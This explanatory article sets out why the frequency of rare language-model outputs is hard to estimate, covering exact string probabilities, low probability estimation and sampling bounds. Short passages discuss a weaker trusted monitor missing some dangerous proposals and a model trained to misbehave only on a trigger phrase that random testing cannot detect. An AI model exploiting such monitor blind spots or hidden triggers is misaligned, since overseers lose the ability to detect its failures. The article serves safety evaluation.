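# Why rare language-model outputs are hard to estimate even though token probabilities can be computed

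## How a language model gives an exact probability to a string

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants and coding agents write their replies by drawing repeatedly from those probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different replies, some of them extremely unlikely. Anyone who has the model can compute the probability of a given reply to a given prompt, however small it is. It is much harder to find out how often the model shows some unwanted behaviour across all the prompts it will receive. Safety testers want to know this frequency because a widely used model answers so many queries that failures too rare to appear in any test can still occur in use.

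### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens. Llama 1, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Common words tend to be one token each, while rarer words consist of several.

One run of the network over a text is a forward pass. At every position in the text it yields a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and this score is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has logit z_i, its probability is

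p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, they add up to 11.11, and the probabilities come out at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. An exponential is never zero, so softmax leaves every token with some probability, even an absurd one.

Most systems also have a temperature setting, T, which divides every logit before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the toy probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The tokens keep the same ranking, but the distribution gets sharper. As T goes to zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit. Always choosing that token is called argmax decoding, also known as greedy decoding or temperature 0. The prompt alone then determines the output, apart from rounding errors.

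### The chain rule and the single forward pass

To write a reply, the system draws one token, appends it to the text, computes the next set of probabilities and draws again. Call the prompt x and the string y, with tokens y_1 to y_n. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance of drawing y_1 and then y_2 is π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1). Applying the same step to each further token gives the chain rule:

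π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · … · π(y_n|x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

Each factor in the product is conditional on all the tokens before it, so the product does not assume that the tokens are independent. If y_n is the last visible token, the product is the probability that the reply begins with y. To get the probability that the reply is exactly y, the string has to include the token that ends the reply.

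One run of the network is enough to compute all n factors in the formula. In the transformer networks behind most current language models, the computation at each position uses only that position and the ones before it. So if one feeds in the prompt and the string together, the logits at the last token of the prompt are the same as if the string were not there, and they give the factor for y_1. The logits at y_1 give the factor for y_2, and so on to the end of the string. This works in a single run because the whole string is already known, whereas during generation the model has to produce each token before it can process it.

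Researchers who study memorization use this calculation. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) measured how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from its training data by feeding in the true passage token by token and adding up the log-probabilities. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, got the same quantity from a single pass over the whole passage, which takes less time than generating one greedy continuation. They also report that the computed probabilities match the frequencies observed when sampling many continuations, as they must in theory.

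Suppose a three-token string has factors 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5. Its probability is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one reply in 200. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the factors, because multiplying many factors can give a number too small for the computer to store. Here the sum is −1.609 − 2.996 − 0.693 = −5.298, and exp(−5.298) is 0.005. For a string with 200 factors of 0.5, the product is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is too small for a standard 32-bit floating-point number, but its logarithm is −138.6, which can be stored easily.

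If each token in a 100-token string has a conditional probability of 0.5, the string has probability 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A forward pass can compute this in a fraction of a second. Generating the string by sampling would take about 10³⁰ replies on average, or about 40 trillion years at a billion replies per second.

Each token in that string had a probability of one half, so the string's tiny probability comes from its length alone. Almost any particular long string is improbable for the same reason. Cooper and colleagues point out that 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of only about 0.5%. The exceptions are mostly memorized text. For a famous 32-token passage from *The Great Gatsby*, they computed a probability of 35.2% under Llama 1 30B, so the model would produce it about once in every three tries.

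When the prompt and the string are both fixed, a rare string's probability is no harder to compute than a common one's. For strings of the same length, a probability of 10⁻³¹ takes as much computation as a probability of 0.3.

### Where "exactly computable" stops

Even in the clean case, the probability is not perfectly exact, because computers round and a graphics processor may add numbers in an order that depends on what else it is running. Two passes over the same text can therefore give slightly different logits. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times on several open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. Roughly 90% of those probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was largest for probabilities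 between 0.1 and 0.9 and negligible near 0 and 1.

That finding concerns absolute changes, so it is less reassuring for rare strings than it looks. Fu and colleagues also found that logits vary about equally at all probability levels. When p is small, a shift of δ in its logit multiplies p by roughly exp(δ), so the relative error does not shrink as p does. Suppose every log-probability in the 100-token string were off by 0.01. If the errors were independent, the string's probability would be off by about 10%. If they all had the same sign, it would be off by a factor of 2.7. Both errors are small compared with thirty orders of magnitude. The number format also has some effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests in which the top token's probability had a typical spread of 0.002 to 0.005 in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and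 0.0003 to 0.0008 in FP16, which keeps more digits. Noise can matter more under argmax decoding, where two nearly tied tokens may swap places and change the rest of the reply.

**Cut-offs in decoding.** Many systems sample from only the most likely tokens instead of the full softmax. Top-k sampling keeps the k tokens with the highest logits, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a total of p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The string's probability can still be computed by applying the same rule to the logits at each step before multiplying, but it differs from the full-softmax probability and is often zero for rare strings. With k = 40, the setting in Cooper and colleagues' book experiments, a single token ranked 41st or lower makes the whole string impossible. In the three-token example, if the token with probability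 0.05 ranks sixth and the system samples with k = 5, the string's probability drops from 0.005 to 0. Argmax decoding is the case k = 1, which gives one string probability 1 and all others 0.

This matters more for rare outputs than for common ones because the cut-offs remove unlikely tokens. Users cannot always turn the cut-offs off. Anthropic's developer documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists 0.99 as the only top-p value that Claude 4.7 and later models accept. A probability from the untruncated softmax would not describe what such a system produces.

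**Several tokenizations of one text.** The chain rule gives the probability of a sequence of tokens, but the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary containing a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The text "cab" can then be produced as cab, c/a/b, ca/b or c/ab, and its true probability is the sum over all four. Standard practice scores only the split the tokenizer would choose. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that softmax gives every token sequence a nonzero probability, so the standard score always omits some of the text's probability and is only a lower bound.

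Computing the full sum is infeasible for real texts. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to tokenize their own abstract with Llama 2's vocabulary. They also proved that computing the sum is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The sum can still be estimated, and in most of their cases the estimates show that the default tokenization carries practically all the probability. Chirkova and colleagues found that including the other tokenizations usually changes the log-likelihood by less than 0.5%, though by up to 2% for some material, such as transcribed speech.

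Those percentages apply to the logarithm of the probability. The 100-token string above has a base-2 log-probability of −100, so a 0.5% gap is half a bit and makes the true probability 1.4 times the computed one. A 2% gap makes it four times the computed one. Occasionally, the default split holds very little of a string's probability. For the string "Hypnopaturist", Geh and colleagues found that the default split (Hyp/nop/atu/rist) holds 0.0004 of the probability and another (Hyp/no/patu/rist) holds 0.9948. Scoring only the default split would understate the string's probability by a factor of about 2,500. Such cases seem to be uncommon in plain English. In text that the models generated freely, Geh and colleagues found that most non-default sequences were not English, and many were code or scripts with unusual characters.

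**Hidden reasoning.** Many current models write a long reasoning trace before the visible answer, and here the difficulty is more serious. Call the trace z. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes the probability of the visible answer as

P(y|x) = Σ_z π(z|x) · π(y|x, z)

with one term for every trace the model could have written. Any one term is easy, since a single pass over prompt, trace and answer gives it. The number of terms is astronomical, and *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) already described sums of this kind as generally intractable to optimize directly. Scoring the answer straight after the prompt, with no trace, doesn't help, because that is the probability of a different event, in which the model answers without reasoning. Nor does scoring it after one sampled trace. Many traces can lead to the same answer, and as *Self-Consistency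 via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out, one of them does not reveal the answer's total support.

Averaging π(y|x, z) over many sampled traces gives an estimate that is correct on average, and it works well if a fair share of traces lead to the answer. But suppose one trace in a million makes the answer nearly certain and the rest make it practically impossible. The answer then has a probability of about one in a million, and a sample of 1,000 traces will miss the rare trace 99.9% of the time. So for a reasoning model, rarity can make a probability hard to estimate even with one prompt and one visible answer. Only the probability of the complete transcript, including the trace, can still be calculated exactly.

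**Interfaces without log-probabilities.** Computing an exact probability requires the logits, or at least the log-probabilities of chosen tokens. Developers have these for their own models, and everyone has them for open-weight models, but outside testers of the leading commercial models often don't. Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and omits the reasoning trace. Its native interface can return a summary of the trace, but a summary can't be used for scoring. For OpenAI's GPT-5 series, a post in the company's developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A user of Google's models reports a similar problem in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and adds that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did return log-probabilities. Without them,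 outside testers mostly have to estimate a string's probability by sampling outputs and counting how often it appears.

A model can leak a passage or give a piece of harmful advice in countless wordings, and the probability of that behaviour for a single prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. In an example from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, an exact quotation has probability 0.1431, and including two near-copies raises the total to 0.3579. They also report that a 50-token passage has more than 10¹² variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Nobody can list all the strings that count as harmful replies in general, so Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the total from samples.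 For some prompts, the first harmful reply appears only after 10,000 or more samples.

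## The probability over a distribution of prompts

A model in use receives many different prompts, and some of them are far more likely than others to lead to a given output. To ask how often a behaviour occurs across all of them, one first has to say how often each prompt occurs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this question into a formal problem, which they call low probability estimation. It has five ingredients:

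- an input space X, which contains every possible prompt
- an output space Y, which contains every possible output
- an input distribution D, which gives each prompt x a probability D(x)
- a model M, which maps each prompt x to an output M(x)
- a property C, which maps an output to 1 if it shows the target behaviour and to 0 if it doesn't

The target probability is

μ = Pr_{x∼D}[C(M(x)) = 1]

In words, μ is the chance that a prompt drawn from D leads to the target behaviour. The task is to estimate μ efficiently, even when it is so small that the behaviour almost never appears in a random sample.

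Once D, M and C are fixed, μ is a definite number, and any estimate of it has a definite error. D and C must be precise enough for a computer to use. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of Wu and Hilton's work by their own organization, the Alignment Research Center, describes C as a "computable boolean property", meaning that a program can return 0 or 1 for any output. D can be any formally specified distribution, such as the texts that a second language model generates, in which case the chain rule gives D(x) for any prompt x. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) count finding a workable D as a key challenge in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*.

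Sometimes an output can't be judged without its prompt. "Yes, you can take those together" is dangerous advice for some pairs of medicines but not others. A footnote in Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* handles this by adding the prompt as an input to C, so C(M(x)) becomes C(x, M(x)) and the rest of the definition stays the same.

### A single target token

Wu and Hilton study the simplest version of the problem. The output is one token, the model uses argmax decoding, and the target behaviour is that this token equals a chosen token t. The target probability is then Pr_{x∼D}[M(x) = t]. Since argmax decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, one can also write it as

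Pr_{x∼D}[z_t(x) > z_i(x) for every i ≠ t]

where z_i(x) is the logit of token i after prompt x. The second form is more useful than it looks. C only records whether t came first, whereas the logits also show by how much it lost, so a prompt on which t narrowly misses looks different from one on which it was never in the running. The definition is still current: Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adopt it and restate the logit condition as a condition on the activations of the last layer, from which the model computes the logits.

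Wu and Hilton tested small transformers on prompts with a fixed length k and independent tokens, so D(x) is a product of k known frequencies, D_1(x_1) · … · D_k(x_k). One distribution draws words and punctuation according to their frequency in English text, which produces incoherent text. Another starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", followed by random capital letters and punctuation.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single token is unlikely to worry anyone, because a filter could block it. Worrying behaviours involve long outputs, or plans that a model carries out in the world. The general definition covers these too, because C can be any computable property of the output.

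### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Take a fixed output y. The phrase "the probability of y" can mean at least three things:

- the string probability π(y|x) for one particular prompt
- the average of π(y|x) over prompts drawn from D
- the share of prompts, weighted by D, on which y is the model's top choice or on which π(y|x) exceeds some threshold

The numbers in the table below are invented. D contains only five prompts, and y is a single token.

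| Prompt | D(x) | π(y\|x) | Probability of the likeliest other token | Is y the top choice? | D(x) · π(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.001 | 0.70 | no | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.02 | 0.55 | no | 0.0060 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.30 | 0.45 | no | 0.0240 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.40 | 0.25 | yes | 0.0060 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.04 | yes | 0.0045 |

The string probability ranges from 0.001 to 0.9, depending on the prompt. Its weighted average is the sum of the last column, 0.0411, so a model that samples its output will produce y about 4.1% of the time. Under argmax decoding, the model produces y only on prompts 4 and 5, where y is the top choice, and these make up 2% of the distribution. The share of prompts on which the probability of y meets a threshold of 0.5 is 0.5%, since only prompt 5 does. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 adds prompts 3 and 4 and raises the share to 10%.

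Prompt 3 accounts for most of the gap between the average and the argmax share. It contributes 58% of the average but nothing to the argmax share, because another token is more probable than y there. The average also depends heavily on the prompts' weights. A tester who tried each of the five prompts equally often would find an average of 32%, about eight times the correct value.

The average probability can be higher or lower than the argmax share. If π(y|x) were 0.001 on every prompt, the average would be 0.001 and the argmax share would normally be zero. For a long string, the average can be much lower than the argmax share. Sampling would produce the 100-token string from the previous section about once in 10³⁰ replies, but argmax decoding would produce it every time if each of its tokens were the top choice at its step.

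By Markov's inequality, the share of prompts with π(y|x) of at least τ can't be larger than the average probability of y over the distribution, divided by τ. If the average is one in a million, at most two prompts in a million can produce y half the time or more. A small share doesn't imply a small average, because a behaviour that stays below the threshold on every prompt can still add up over many prompts.

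*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) makes similar distinctions for behaviours instead of single strings. The elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled reply to a given prompt shows the behaviour. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts that produce the behaviour routinely, meaning that their elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once when the model gives one sampled reply to each of n prompts. If the prompts are drawn independently from D, this risk is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, where μ is the average elicitation probability over D. In the toy table, ten prompts give a 34% chance of seeing y at least once.

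Jones and colleagues correctly classify Wu and Hilton's target probability as a behaviour frequency, but it is also an average elicitation probability. Under argmax decoding, each elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, so the average equals the share above any threshold below 1. The three quantities differ only when the model samples.

Different measures of how often a model gives harmful replies across a set of requests can produce very different results. Angell and colleagues tested several safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. With argmax decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to every request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%, a difference of about ten percentage points. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance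 of producing at least one harmful reply in that many samples, so the sampling results are roughly the share of requests above that threshold. Calculating the average probability of a harmful reply would require the rate for each request, which neither measure provides.

### The average as a sum over prompts

Written out in full, the average is

Σ_x D(x) · π(y|x)

with one term for every possible prompt. Each term is cheap. D(x) is a product of known frequencies in Wu and Hilton's setting, and one forward pass gives π(y|x). The trouble is how many terms there are. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and their English prompts are 26 tokens long, which allows 48,262²⁶ sequences, or about 6 × 10¹²¹. A computer that had run a billion billion forward passes per second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

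That count is an upper bound, because the first token of these prompts is a fixed start marker and the others have to be words or punctuation. Even if only 20,000 tokens were allowed at each of the other 25 positions, there would still be about 3 × 10¹⁰⁷ prompts. A 26-token prompt is also very short. With the full vocabulary, there are more than 10⁴⁶⁸³ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

Although the tokens in these prompts are independent, the sum doesn't split into a separate sum for each position, because a transformer combines information across positions. The effect of the tenth token on the output, for example, depends on the other tokens. If π(y|x) were also a product, with a separate factor for each position in the prompt, the whole sum would equal the product of 26 small sums, with about 1.25 million terms in total, and a laptop could compute it in a moment.

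If D covers only a short list of prompts, we can compute the probability exactly by running the model on each one and adding up the weights, as in the toy table. The Alignment Research Center points out that this is of little use for rare failures, because if nobody can find a prompt that causes the failure, the list won't include one and the exact answer for the list will be zero. D therefore has to be broad enough to include prompts that no one has thought of.

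Probably no fast algorithm can accurately estimate μ for every possible model. Alignment Research Center notes that accurately estimating the average of an arbitrary efficiently computable function is at least NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. For example, if a model misbehaves only when the prompt spells out a solution to a particular logic puzzle, an estimate of μ that was reliable to within a factor of two would reveal whether μ is zero, and hence whether the puzzle has a solution. This result leaves open how well μ can be estimated for the models that people actually train.

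### Two sources of randomness

When a model samples its output, chance enters twice: once in which prompt arrives, and again in which reply the model draws. The target probability has to cover both:

μ = Σ_x D(x) · Σ_y π(y|x) · C(y)

The inner sum is the elicitation probability of prompt x, and the outer sum averages it over the prompts.

Wu and Hilton's definition can cover the second source even though M gives a single output for each prompt. In the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton explains that the random numbers a computer uses to sample a reply can be counted as part of the input. D then supplies a prompt and a string of random bits, which together determine the model's output. The formal problem is the same, only with a larger input space.

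For measurement, though, it helps to separate the randomness in the prompts from the randomness in the sampled outputs. Wang (2025) does this for ordinary benchmarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using the law of total variance. It splits the total variance of a score into the variance between questions and the average variance between repeated answers to one question. In the toy table, the variance of "did y appear?" is 0.0411 × 0.9589 = 0.0394, of which 0.0121 comes from differences between prompts and 0.0273 from sampling outputs. Sampling more replies to the same prompts reduces only the uncertainty from the second part. Under argmax decoding the second part is zero, so all the variance comes from differences between prompts.

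Much of the recent work on rare outputs holds the prompt fixed and studies only the second source. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful reply to one request at a time. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) gave a small model trained on children's stories the same opening every time, a sentence about a big forest that breaks off in the middle of the word "rhinoceros". They generated about four million continuations of 100 tokens each to see how often the text was very hard to read.

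Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also keep the prompt fixed in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They describe Wu and Hilton's problem as the other case, in which a deterministic model receives random inputs. Even with a fixed prompt, the remaining sum has many terms. They count about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

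An accurate estimate for one prompt may be of very little use for predicting the probability for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of the 25 rewordings. The worst of 25 is an extreme case, but these were ordinary paraphrases that different users might type.

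### Turning a vague behaviour into a formal property

The definition needs a C that returns 0 or 1, and most behaviours that people care about don't come with one. A second model can compute C instead. Wu and Hilton's example is the event that M writes buggy code. GPT-4 is given M's output along with the question "Does this code contain any bugs? Let's think step by step." C is 1 if GPT-4 ends its answer with YES, and 0 otherwise. A program can run this procedure on any output, but C is a fixed function only if the grader's version, instructions and decoding are fixed too. If the grader samples its answer, one can again count its random numbers as part of the input.

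Angell and colleagues also do this. Their judge for harmful requests scores each reply from 0 to 1, and they count a reply as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. A different cut-off would define a different C, and so a different μ.

The estimate therefore measures how often the grader outputs YES, which may differ from how often the code has bugs. Even a precise formula can measure the wrong thing. Dorman and colleagues measured the difficulty of stories with a standard readability index, which rises with the number of letters per word and words per sentence. One of the highest-scoring stories was about a friend named "Trurururu", with the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. It was rated as advanced reading because the name was so long.

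False alarms especially distort estimates of rare behaviours. Suppose that one output in a million is harmful, and that a grader flags 90% of harmful outputs and one in 10,000 harmless ones. It will flag about 101 outputs per million, of which fewer than one is harmful. Even a perfect estimate of C's frequency would then overstate the frequency of harmful outputs about a hundredfold. The estimate can be close only if the false-alarm rate is well below the rate of the behaviour.

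A different problem is that the check for catastrophes can miss some of them. The Alignment Research Center considers having a weaker, trusted model check a stronger model's proposals. If the checker has at least a small chance of recognizing each dangerous proposal, μ will be too low but will still show that something is wrong. If it has no chance of recognizing some of them, a model that makes only those proposals would look perfectly safe, however good the estimate of μ. Hilton also treats defining a catastrophe as a separate problem that an estimation method wouldn't solve, but the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers are more likely to find a usable definition than a good way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

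## How many samples direct sampling needs

The obvious way to estimate μ is direct sampling, also called naive Monte Carlo. We draw n prompts from D, run the model on each, and count the outputs that show the target behaviour. If K outputs do, the estimate is K/n. This estimate is correct on average for any μ and n, and it requires only the model's outputs. Few methods do much better for common behaviours, but for rare ones the number of samples needed grows as 1/μ.

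### The one-over-μ law

Each draw is a hit with probability μ, independently of the others. (If the model samples its output, a draw is a new prompt plus one sampled reply, and everything below still holds.) The number of hits then follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(K = k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) · μ^k · (1 − μ)^(n−k)

Setting k to zero gives the chance of seeing nothing at all:

Pr(K = 0) = (1 − μ)ⁿ ≈ exp(−nμ)

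The approximation is very good when μ is small. With n = 1/μ, the chance of no hits is exp(−1), or 37%, so a tester who draws a million prompts to look for a one-in-a-million behaviour has only a 63% chance of seeing it. The average number of hits is one, but some sets of a million prompts contain two or three and many contain none. A 95% chance of at least one hit requires exp(−nμ) = 0.05, which gives n = (ln 20)/μ, or about 3.0/μ.

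Seeing a behaviour once is a long way from measuring its frequency. The variance of K is nμ(1 − μ), so the estimate K/n has a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/n). Dividing by μ gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − μ)/(nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ)

For a rare behaviour, the relative standard error depends almost entirely on the expected number of hits, nμ. It is about 10% when the tester expects a hundred hits, which requires about 100/μ draws.

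Roughly a third of estimates miss the true value by more than one standard error. For an estimate to be within 10% of the true value 95% of the time, 1.96 standard errors must be at most 10% of that value. This takes (1.96/0.1)² ≈ 384 expected hits.

| Target probability μ | Draws for a 63% chance of a hit (1/μ) | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit (3/μ) | Draws for a 10% relative standard error (100/μ) | Draws to be within 10%, 95% of the time (384/μ) |
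|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 384,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million | 38.4 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion | 3.84 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion | 384 billion |

At 1,000 outputs per second, the 100 billion draws in the bottom row would take a little over three years.

These figures use relative error because a useless estimate can have a tiny absolute error. If a behaviour has μ = 10⁻⁷, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.0000001. But over a billion queries, that estimate implies no failures, while users will see about a hundred. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue on similar grounds that statisticians should define the margin of error for a rare event relative to the size of the proportion.

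### What zero hits show

A tester with a limited budget and a rare behaviour will usually get zero hits. The estimate is then zero, which is almost certainly wrong, but the result still rules out large values of μ. If μ were 1%, a run of 1,000 draws without a hit would have a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The largest μ that still leaves a clean run a 5% chance is the solution of

(1 − μ)ⁿ = 0.05

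which is μ ≈ 3.0/n. This is the rule of three: after n draws without a hit, the 95% upper bound on μ is about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. It examined published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, these results were still compatible with complication rates as high as 0.4% to 12%.

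When there are some hits, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the μ at which a count this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the μ at which a count this high or higher would have a 2.5% chance. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a bell-curve approximation. Scholz (2007) spells out what this means for the one-sided bounds: their minimum probability of covering the true value equals the stated confidence level. For large n and small μ, the 95% intervals are:

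- 0 hits: from 0 to 3.7/n
- 1 hit: from 0.025/n to 5.6/n
- 10 hits: from 4.8/n to 18.4/n
- 100 hits: from 81/n to 122/n

The first upper limit is 3.7/n instead of 3/n because the two-sided interval allows 2.5% error at each end, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% at one end. A single hit is important to a safety team because it proves that the behaviour exists, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the behaviour occurs, since the upper end of its interval is 220 times the lower end.

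The 95% means that if μ were above 3/n, fewer than one test in twenty would produce zero hits. It is not the probability that μ is below 3/n, which would require a prior, meaning a distribution of beliefs about μ before the test. Zero hits contain so little information that the choice of prior matters a lot. If every μ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the mean estimate after n draws with no hits is about 1/n. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for assuming little, gives half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can give conflicting advice, and that 95% upper bounds may mislead when used in later calculations. Suppose a laboratory tests for 100 different behaviours in the same n draws and sees none. Adding the 100 upper bounds gives 300/n, but the event "at least one of the 100 behaviours" also had zero hits, so its upper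 bound is only 3/n.

If n samples contain no hits, they give little information about how far below 3/n the target probability lies. In Wu and Hilton's example, a sample mean of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The chance of zero hits in a million draws is 99.99% for the first value and practically 100% for the second, so seeing no hits favours the smaller value by a factor of only 1.0001. Over ten billion queries, though, a model with the larger probability would fail about once, while one with the smaller probability would almost certainly never fail.

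By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3N draws without a failure to show with 95% confidence that μ is below one in N. If a model will answer N queries and even one failure is too many, the test has to be about three times as large as the deployment, and passing it shows only that the expected number of failures is below one.

All these bounds assume independent draws from D. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption for tasks that each start in a fresh session, but notes that it fails for long conversations and for agents, where the outcome of one task can affect the next through memory or tools. The assumption can also fail in an ordinary test set. Suppose a tester makes a million prompts by rewording 1,000 questions 1,000 times each. If the behaviour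 depends only on the question, the sample is only as informative as 1,000 independent draws. If the behaviour never appears, the upper bound on its rate is then 0.3% instead of three in a million.

### Cars and flight software

The one-over-μ law also applies to testing self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far these cars would have to travel without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

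That is the best case, in which nobody dies. To measure a fatality rate equal to that of human drivers to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive for 400 years, covering 8.8 billion miles and causing about 96 deaths. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then without a fatality. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a fatality rate up to about 210 times the human one. Kalra and Paddock also point out that a safer car is harder to assess, because it produces fewer of the events that testers count.

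The requirements for aircraft are much stricter. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the average wait for one failure is 10¹⁰ hours, which is 1.14 million years on one computer or 114 years on 10,000, and a decent estimate needs far more than one failure.

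Fixing bugs as they turn up doesn't get around this. In an earlier experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, programmers removed six bugs from a program one after another, and its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear once. Each repair makes the next failure harder to find, and there is no obvious reason to expect otherwise when developers train a language model on the failures they have found.

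Language models are easier to test than cars, because a test query costs very little and thousands can run at once. Butler and Finelli considered this kind of accelerated testing too. A program that receives ten inputs per second in use, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs the full 1.14 million years of testing. If it received only one input per month, the same flight requirement could be checked in 16 days. The testing time depends on how fast testers can run the system compared with how fast the world uses it. This ratio is unfavorable for a popular language model. If the model answers a billion queries a day, showing that it fails less than once a year would take about 1.1 trillion test queries without a failure, or three years' worth of its traffic.

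### No analysis of the same draws escapes the law

A cleverer statistical method could get little more out of the same n draws than counting hits does, as a thought experiment with two models shows. Model A never shows the target behaviour. Model B gives the same outputs as A except on a set of prompts S, where it always shows the behaviour. For example, someone might have trained B to misbehave whenever the prompt contains a certain odd phrase. If S has total probability μ under D, the target probability is 0 for A and μ for B.

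Suppose a tester draws n prompts from D and runs both models on them. With probability (1 − μ)ⁿ, none of the prompts is in S. In that case, the tester's records for A and B are identical, including the logits if B matches A in those as well, so any analysis of the records must give the same answer for both models.

Suppose the method must return either "absent" or "present at rate μ", and may be wrong with probability at most δ on each model. On A, it returns "absent" with probability at least 1 − δ. So the probability that it returns "absent" on A and that no prompt falls in S is at least (1 − μ)ⁿ − δ. Whenever both happen, it also returns "absent" on B, which is wrong. Since the method may be wrong about B with probability at most δ, it follows that (1 − μ)ⁿ ≤ 2δ, and therefore

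n ≥ ln(1/(2δ)) / (−ln(1 − μ)) ≈ ln(1/(2δ)) / μ

The proof still works if the method uses its own random numbers, because we can give it the same ones for both models. With δ = 5%, the minimum is 2.3/μ draws. The simplest method, which returns "present" if there is at least one hit, needs 3.0/μ, so a better method could save at most about a quarter of the draws.

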